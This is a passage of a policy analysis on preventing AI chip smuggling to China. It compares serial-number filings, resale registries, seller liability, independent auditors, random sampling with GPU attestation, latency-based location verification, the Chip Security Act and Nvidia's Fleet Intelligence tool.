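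## What would keep the record of each unit intact?

Inspecting randomly chosen servers requires a list to choose from. No government has a complete list of AI servers, and companies' own lists often stop matching after a sale or two. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed several fixes since 2023, each suited to a different kind of failure.

| Remedy | What it would record | Failure it suits best | Who would pay most |
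|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers on export filings | The units that left a country and their declared buyer | A distributor in between whose papers give only quantities | Exporters |
| A registry with compulsory resale reports | Each new owner and address | A distributor in between, or a resale after an honest first sale | Every seller, and small resellers most for their size |
| Liability for later diversion | Nothing directly, but sellers would have a reason to keep records | A first buyer who lies | Sellers |
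| Independent auditors | What is at a site on the day of a visit | A corrupt insider | Importers |
| Location checks by the chip | Roughly where a running chip is | An honest sale followed by diversion | The chipmaker |

### Serial numbers on export filings

The simplest fix would be to require exporters of AI servers to put identification numbers on their US filings, as exporters of used cars already must. An exporter of 100 eight-GPU servers would attach a spreadsheet of 1,000 numbers (800 for the GPUs, 100 for the boards that hold them and 100 for the chassis), which the server maker already has. If one of the GPUs turned up in Shanghai, BIS could find the exporter and the declared buyer in its own files, even if the companies had discarded theirs after five years. BIS could also automatically check new filings for numbers that Nvidia never issued or that another exporter had already used,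 either of which would be a good reason to inspect the shipment.

Requiring serial numbers in export filings only works if exporters declare their goods truthfully. The Houston ring called its boards "adapters", so its filings would have needed no serial numbers. A server shipped straight from Taiwan to Singapore needs no US filing, so Taiwan and other manufacturing countries would have to adopt the same rule.

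### A registry with compulsory resale reports

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS keep a central registry of exported AI chips, and that owners report whenever they resell, destroy or lose one. Grunewald and Fist drafted a leaner version in 2025, based on an existing reporting duty for thermal-imaging cameras:

- It covers changes of owner or address that involve a foreign company or place, if they exceed 100 items in any three months.
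- The owner before the transfer must report it by the end of the following month.
- The report gives each item's serial number, and the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever runs the new site.
- It also states whether the owner has declared the item lost.

Moving servers between two of a company's buildings counts as a change of address. Under this rule, Megaspeed would have had to tell BIS where its servers went after a Malaysian data centre removed the company in April 2026.

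Aperia's alleged sales show why the draft adds up transfers over three months. It sold about 22 servers at a time, but its sales averaged almost 300 servers every three months. If Aperia had reported the sales, BIS would have seen a supposed end user selling its servers, and if it hadn't, a single server found at the buyer's site would have exposed the missing report.

It is unclear whether the draft would count an eight-GPU server as one item or eight, because its category of goods includes whole computers. If a server counts as one, Flying Tiger could have passed on all 74 of its allegedly diverted servers without filing a report. The draft also excludes sales between two American companies in the United States, so Bitworks would not have had to report selling GPUs to Janford.

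A smuggler will not report a delivery to Shenzhen, but the registry would still show the last owner who did report, and investigators could start there. The registry would be stronger if buyers also had to confirm what they received, because a seller's report of an invented sale to an honest company would then conflict with that company's own report.

Grunewald and Fist expect the cost to be small, because large sellers already track this information and small ones have few sales to report. Enforcing the rule abroad would be harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that full coverage of re-exports would need help from foreign governments that may not give it.

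Companies may co-operate more readily if they get something in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests exempting companies with a good record from licensing if they report every resale and relocation of their chips. It also recommends that officials verify the disposal of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete. Without that check, reporting a GPU as scrapped would be the easiest way to hide that it had gone to China.

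### Should sellers pay for later diversion?

Under current law, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if they have "knowledge" of its plans in the legal sense. Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards companies for doing the limited checks that keep them out of legal trouble and otherwise learning as little as possible about the final owner.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes assigning responsibility for a diverted chip to the latest holder in its chain of custody. Every seller would then want a signed receipt listing the serial numbers, because it would remain responsible for any chip it could not prove it had handed over.

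This rule is weak when the latest recorded holder is a front company. Hao Global had "virtually no assets", so it could not have paid a large fine, and Lenovo would have escaped responsibility as soon as Hao Global signed for the boards.

A tougher rule could make the seller pay if its buyer cannot. With a fine equal to the value of the diverted goods and even a 5% chance of diversion, Lenovo's expected fine on Hsu's $55.6 million order would have been $2.8 million, far more than the cost of sending someone to meet the supposed user in Thailand.

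Such a rule might also help against corrupt insiders, since a board that expected to pay for diverted servers would have more reason to support its compliance team against a co-founder. But it would make it harder for honest newcomers to buy servers. A server maker could reasonably decide that no small company in Malaysia was worth the risk. The server maker would also have a reason to keep quiet about any diversion it discovered, unless the law reduced the penalty for companies that came forward.

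In principle, foreign resellers are already liable under American law. BIS can fine them without another government's consent, but prosecutors need an arrest and usually an extradition to put anyone on trial. A fine may not deter a company that has no American assets and can quickly start trading under a new name.

### Auditors whom sales staff do not choose

In both the Supermicro and Keelung cases, insiders allegedly arranged or attended inspections. The obvious solution is to have someone with no stake in the sale do the inspecting.

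Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* summarises an IAPS proposal for independent export auditors. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise any who did not follow those plans. For certain exports, the importer would have to hire an auditor to visit the site, compare the number of servers with the records and inspect a few randomly chosen servers more closely.

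By the proposal's estimate, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for an inspection that includes opening and testing servers. Even at ten times that cost, the total would be only 0.05% of the chips' price.

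The estimate assumes that auditors visit the largest sites more often. This is an efficient way to find a random chip, since most chips are at large sites, but a reseller with 50 servers in a warehouse could go a long time without a visit.

Letting the importer choose the auditor is a more serious weakness. Company-1 allegedly entertained a Supermicro compliance worker during the August 2025 audit. If Company-1 could have hired its own auditor, it would presumably have looked for a lenient one. BIS's power to withdraw accreditation would discourage this, but only if BIS found out. It would be safer for BIS to assign an auditor at random from its list and bill the importer.

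Avellar and Grunewald add precautions that follow from the Supermicro indictment. The company would give the names and credentials of its representatives before the visit, and inspectors would check them on arrival. This might have stopped Sun from introducing himself as "Michael" from the law firm. Inspectors would also examine the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment worked.

Live video would be cheaper than a visit. An auditor could tell the site's staff where to walk, which server to open and what code to hold up to the camera. Avellar and Grunewald rate this less reliable than going in person, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video. Even a genuine video would prove very little if it showed only closed boxes.

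An honest employee may notice a fraud long before an auditor does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports to BIS. It passed the Senate unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Grunewald and Fist suggest following the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so a similar case could earn an informant at least $30 million, an amount few front companies could match.

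### How many servers does an inspector need to check?

Inspectors can detect missing units by checking a small random sample, if the check is reliable. If a fraction *f* of the units is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* units includes at least one missing unit is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 10% missing and a sample of 29, that chance is 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95%.

| Share of units missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
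|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the stock, so 29 units are enough whether the owner has 2,000 servers or 200,000. A diversion on the scale that people suspect at Megaspeed would take fewer checks to find. If 50,000 of its 136,000 GPUs were missing, a sample of seven would have a 96% chance of including a missing one.

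But inspectors have to draw their sample from a complete list, and Nvidia's count of sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 GPUs short. This is the main reason to combine inspections with a registry.

CNAS applied the same formula to all exported chips worldwide. For an assumed stock of one million, it calculated that 229 inspections would give 90% confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 chips. Keeping that confidence in every six-month period would take about 460 inspections a year. The programme would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff. At ten million chips, CNAS's rule of one inspection for every 2,000 chips gives 5,000 inspections a year, more than three times the roughly 1,500 end-use checks that BIS makes each year for all kinds of goods.

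A gap does not prove smuggling either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If an honest data centre replaced GPUs at that rate and its list was a year old, it would have about a 49% chance of failing on at least one unit in a sample of 149. Inspectors would therefore need to accept good explanations, and owners would need to report replacements to the registry.

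Replicas cause a much bigger problem, because the formula only works if the inspector recognises every gap in the sample. If replicas with valid labels have replaced 10% of the servers, an inspector who only reads the labels on 29 servers has no chance of finding the problem. An inspector who spots one replica in five has a 44% chance with 29 servers, and would have to check 149 to get back to 95%.

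To avoid this, the inspector can switch on each chosen server and identify its GPUs through a process called attestation. Each recent Nvidia GPU contains its own secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends a random number, the GPU signs it with the key, and Nvidia's records show which GPU the signature belongs to. Neither a replica nor a different GPU with a copied sticker could produce that signature. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers for quick screening and attestation for confirmation.

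Testing 29 servers this way would take longer than reading 29 labels, and a warehouse would need a bench with enough power for each one. The inspector, not the customer, also has to choose which units to test, and has to do so only after arriving.

CNAS and IAPS also propose checking chips without a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those GPUs to an American embassy or commercial office, with a spare to use in the meantime. The deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country, although this is less convincing for places a few hours' flight from China. The method suits ordinary GPUs better than the liquid-cooled boards in an NVL72 rack, which are much harder to remove and ship.

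### Asking the chip where it is

All of these checks show where a chip was on one day, but a location check using the chip itself could be repeated every hour. A landmark server, a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip.

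For example, if a GPU responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of it. The GPU could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A faster private line would not help a smuggler much, since even light in a vacuum would take 17 milliseconds.

A slow answer doesn't by itself show where a chip is, since the chip could be far away or on a congested network. Timing must also be more precise over short distances. Fuzhou in China is only about 250 kilometres from Taipei, so a landmark in Taipei would need an answer within 2.5 milliseconds to rule it out. Regulators would therefore need many landmarks near China. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million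 a year.

A rudimentary version of the method reportedly already works on the H100. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret and on nobody taking control of a landmark. It cannot follow a server through shipping and storage, because a chip in a box can't respond.

That last limitation matters less if a registry shows which chips should be responding. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a registry with location verification for this reason. Grunewald and Fist propose asking buyers to verify each chip's location within a month of shipment. Company-1 would have struggled to do this because its replicas could not have responded and the real servers were allegedly in China. Its allies at Supermicro might have blamed a delay at the data centre, but that excuse would have become less believable every month.

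The check is especially suited to catching diversion after an honest sale, because it continues after the sellers have lost interest. An owner who moved the chips to China could disconnect them from the landmarks, but the loss of contact would be a warning. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) makes this point about large numbers of chips disconnecting at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the mechanism must always be on, because one the owner can disable cannot prove that a chip is not in use elsewhere.

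### Who would read the reports?

More records will help only if BIS acts on them, and its recent performance is not encouraging. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 verifications for about 9.3 million exports, or roughly one for every 14,600 exports.

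Of those 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's computer system long after they should have been closed. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and staff had not finished processing the other 76 on time. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory, but nobody had put the Chinese company on the watch list. Managers learned about the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the system cannot send reminders.

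These figures cover all kinds of goods, and BIS has accepted the auditors' recommendations. But an agency that lost track of 99 checks would find it hard to track millions of serial numbers. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could run their notification scheme without a larger budget. That may be true of collecting spreadsheets by email, but comparing them and investigating discrepancies would take better software and more people.

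BIS should be able to afford some of this. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025, and The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports a 23% increase for 2026, which would make it about $235 million. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the gap, so they would give much of the work to companies and accredited auditors. Grunewald counts only one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

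### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on these questions is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It would make the Commerce Department require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether they have been diverted.

The Chip Security Act might not lead to tracking, though people often describe it as a chip-tracking bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which also counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as a mechanism, and points out that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice. Commerce would decide which kind of mechanism to require. If it chose audits that gave companies weeks of notice, the law could produce more inspections like the one at Company-1.

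The bill would give Commerce a year to require the mechanisms and to make companies report failed checks and tampering, up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The requirement applies when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not have covered Hao Global's purchase from Lenovo, which was a sale within the United States. A location check might still have covered those boards if Nvidia had put the same firmware in every chip, which would probably be simpler than making separate versions for export.

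Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said in July 2026 that a Senate amendment would include it along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. On 3 December, Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the year-end package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His endorsement was important because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

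### Nvidia's own measures

Without waiting for the bill, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to check whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This is a good start but a small share of the total, since Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000.

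The new requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but not obviously to a server trader like Flying Tiger or an American front company like Janford. Neither of those two would be likely to volunteer. Nvidia could reach more such companies by requiring every buyer to use the software in order to receive warranty coverage and updates.

Nvidia has also decided that its new chief compliance officer will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, instead of through a committee as it had earlier planned. AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) describes the worries that followed. Access to Huang could help the compliance officer stop a shipment quickly. But Huang is also responsible for sales, and Supermicro's compliance team allegedly struggled to keep its holds in place against a senior colleague who wanted the orders.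 Reporting directly to the board will matter most when Huang and the compliance officer disagree.

### Objections and replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that requiring a location feature in chips could compromise the systems that use them, including those of American allies. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, and that adding location would require little technical change.

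Any new firmware can contain a bug that attackers exploit, but the size of the risk depends on what the feature can do. An attacker can do much less with a function that only signs a random number than with one that can read data or switch the chip off.

The technology's readiness is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, but eighteen days later it made its own software compulsory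 for some customers, which supports Foster's account. Only wide use is likely to show whether the checks would withstand a determined attempt to cheat them.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to a registry than to location checks. A competitor who saw a list of every owner and address would learn how much computing power each company has and where each company is growing. Hackers would also want the list, and BIS's computer systems are old. American export filings are already confidential, and BIS could give each auditor only the entries for the sites it was about to visit. Even so, BIS should probably fix its systems before it stores the list there.

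Cost is a weaker objection, at least for Nvidia. The highest estimate for the landmark network, $12.5 million a year, is about what Nvidia's data-centre business earns in 15 minutes. Reporting would be a greater burden for a small reseller, which is one argument for exempting small sales. But smugglers would then use small sales, so the threshold would have to be low.

Industry groups also fear losing sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A buyer in Indonesia might prefer a Chinese chip that does not report to an American company. The CAIS Action Fund argues instead that BIS could approve more exports if it could see where the chips were. That argument would be persuasive if BIS promised something specific, such as dropping the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysian data centres whose chips regularly respond to location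 checks. If buyers face the checks as well as the licences, they will have good reason to complain.

### What an international agreement could use

Besides export controls, several of these papers discuss agreements in which countries would limit or monitor AI development. Each country would have to declare its chips, and the others would want to confirm that it had those chips and no undeclared ones.

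Sampling and attestation would work well for declared chips, but undeclared chips are harder to find. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities in its early years, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. Similarly, inspecting every declared data centre would not reveal one that a government had left off its list.

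A registry that begins at the factory could help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each chip when it is made, then recording its owners, transfers and declared use in a database that is hard to alter. Inspectors could then compare the registry with what countries declare to find missing chips. For example, if factories had made ten million chips, countries had declared 9.5 million and inspectors had confirmed that 200,000 were scrapped, 300,000 would be unaccounted for, and inspectors would know their serial numbers.

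Chips sold before the registry began would make the total less accurate, as would Chinese-made chips unless China registered them too. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which suggests how much computing power could be missing from the start. China might have to be allowed to declare the smuggled chips without penalty. *The Closing Window* therefore urges governments to identify existing stocks now. It also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and renting them computing power instead. This would make chips easier to count by keeping them in a few large data centres, but it would leave small companies dependent on the large cloud firms.

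Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers registries in which data centres list the jobs they run. It warns that an operator could probably fool a simple version by splitting one large job to look like several small ones.

American export controls could provide some of the records for such an agreement. According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would allow but not require Commerce to record where each exported advanced chip is and who operates it. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. If Commerce chose not to keep them, negotiators would have to rebuild each chip's history from the files of Nvidia, its server makers and whichever resellers are still in business.
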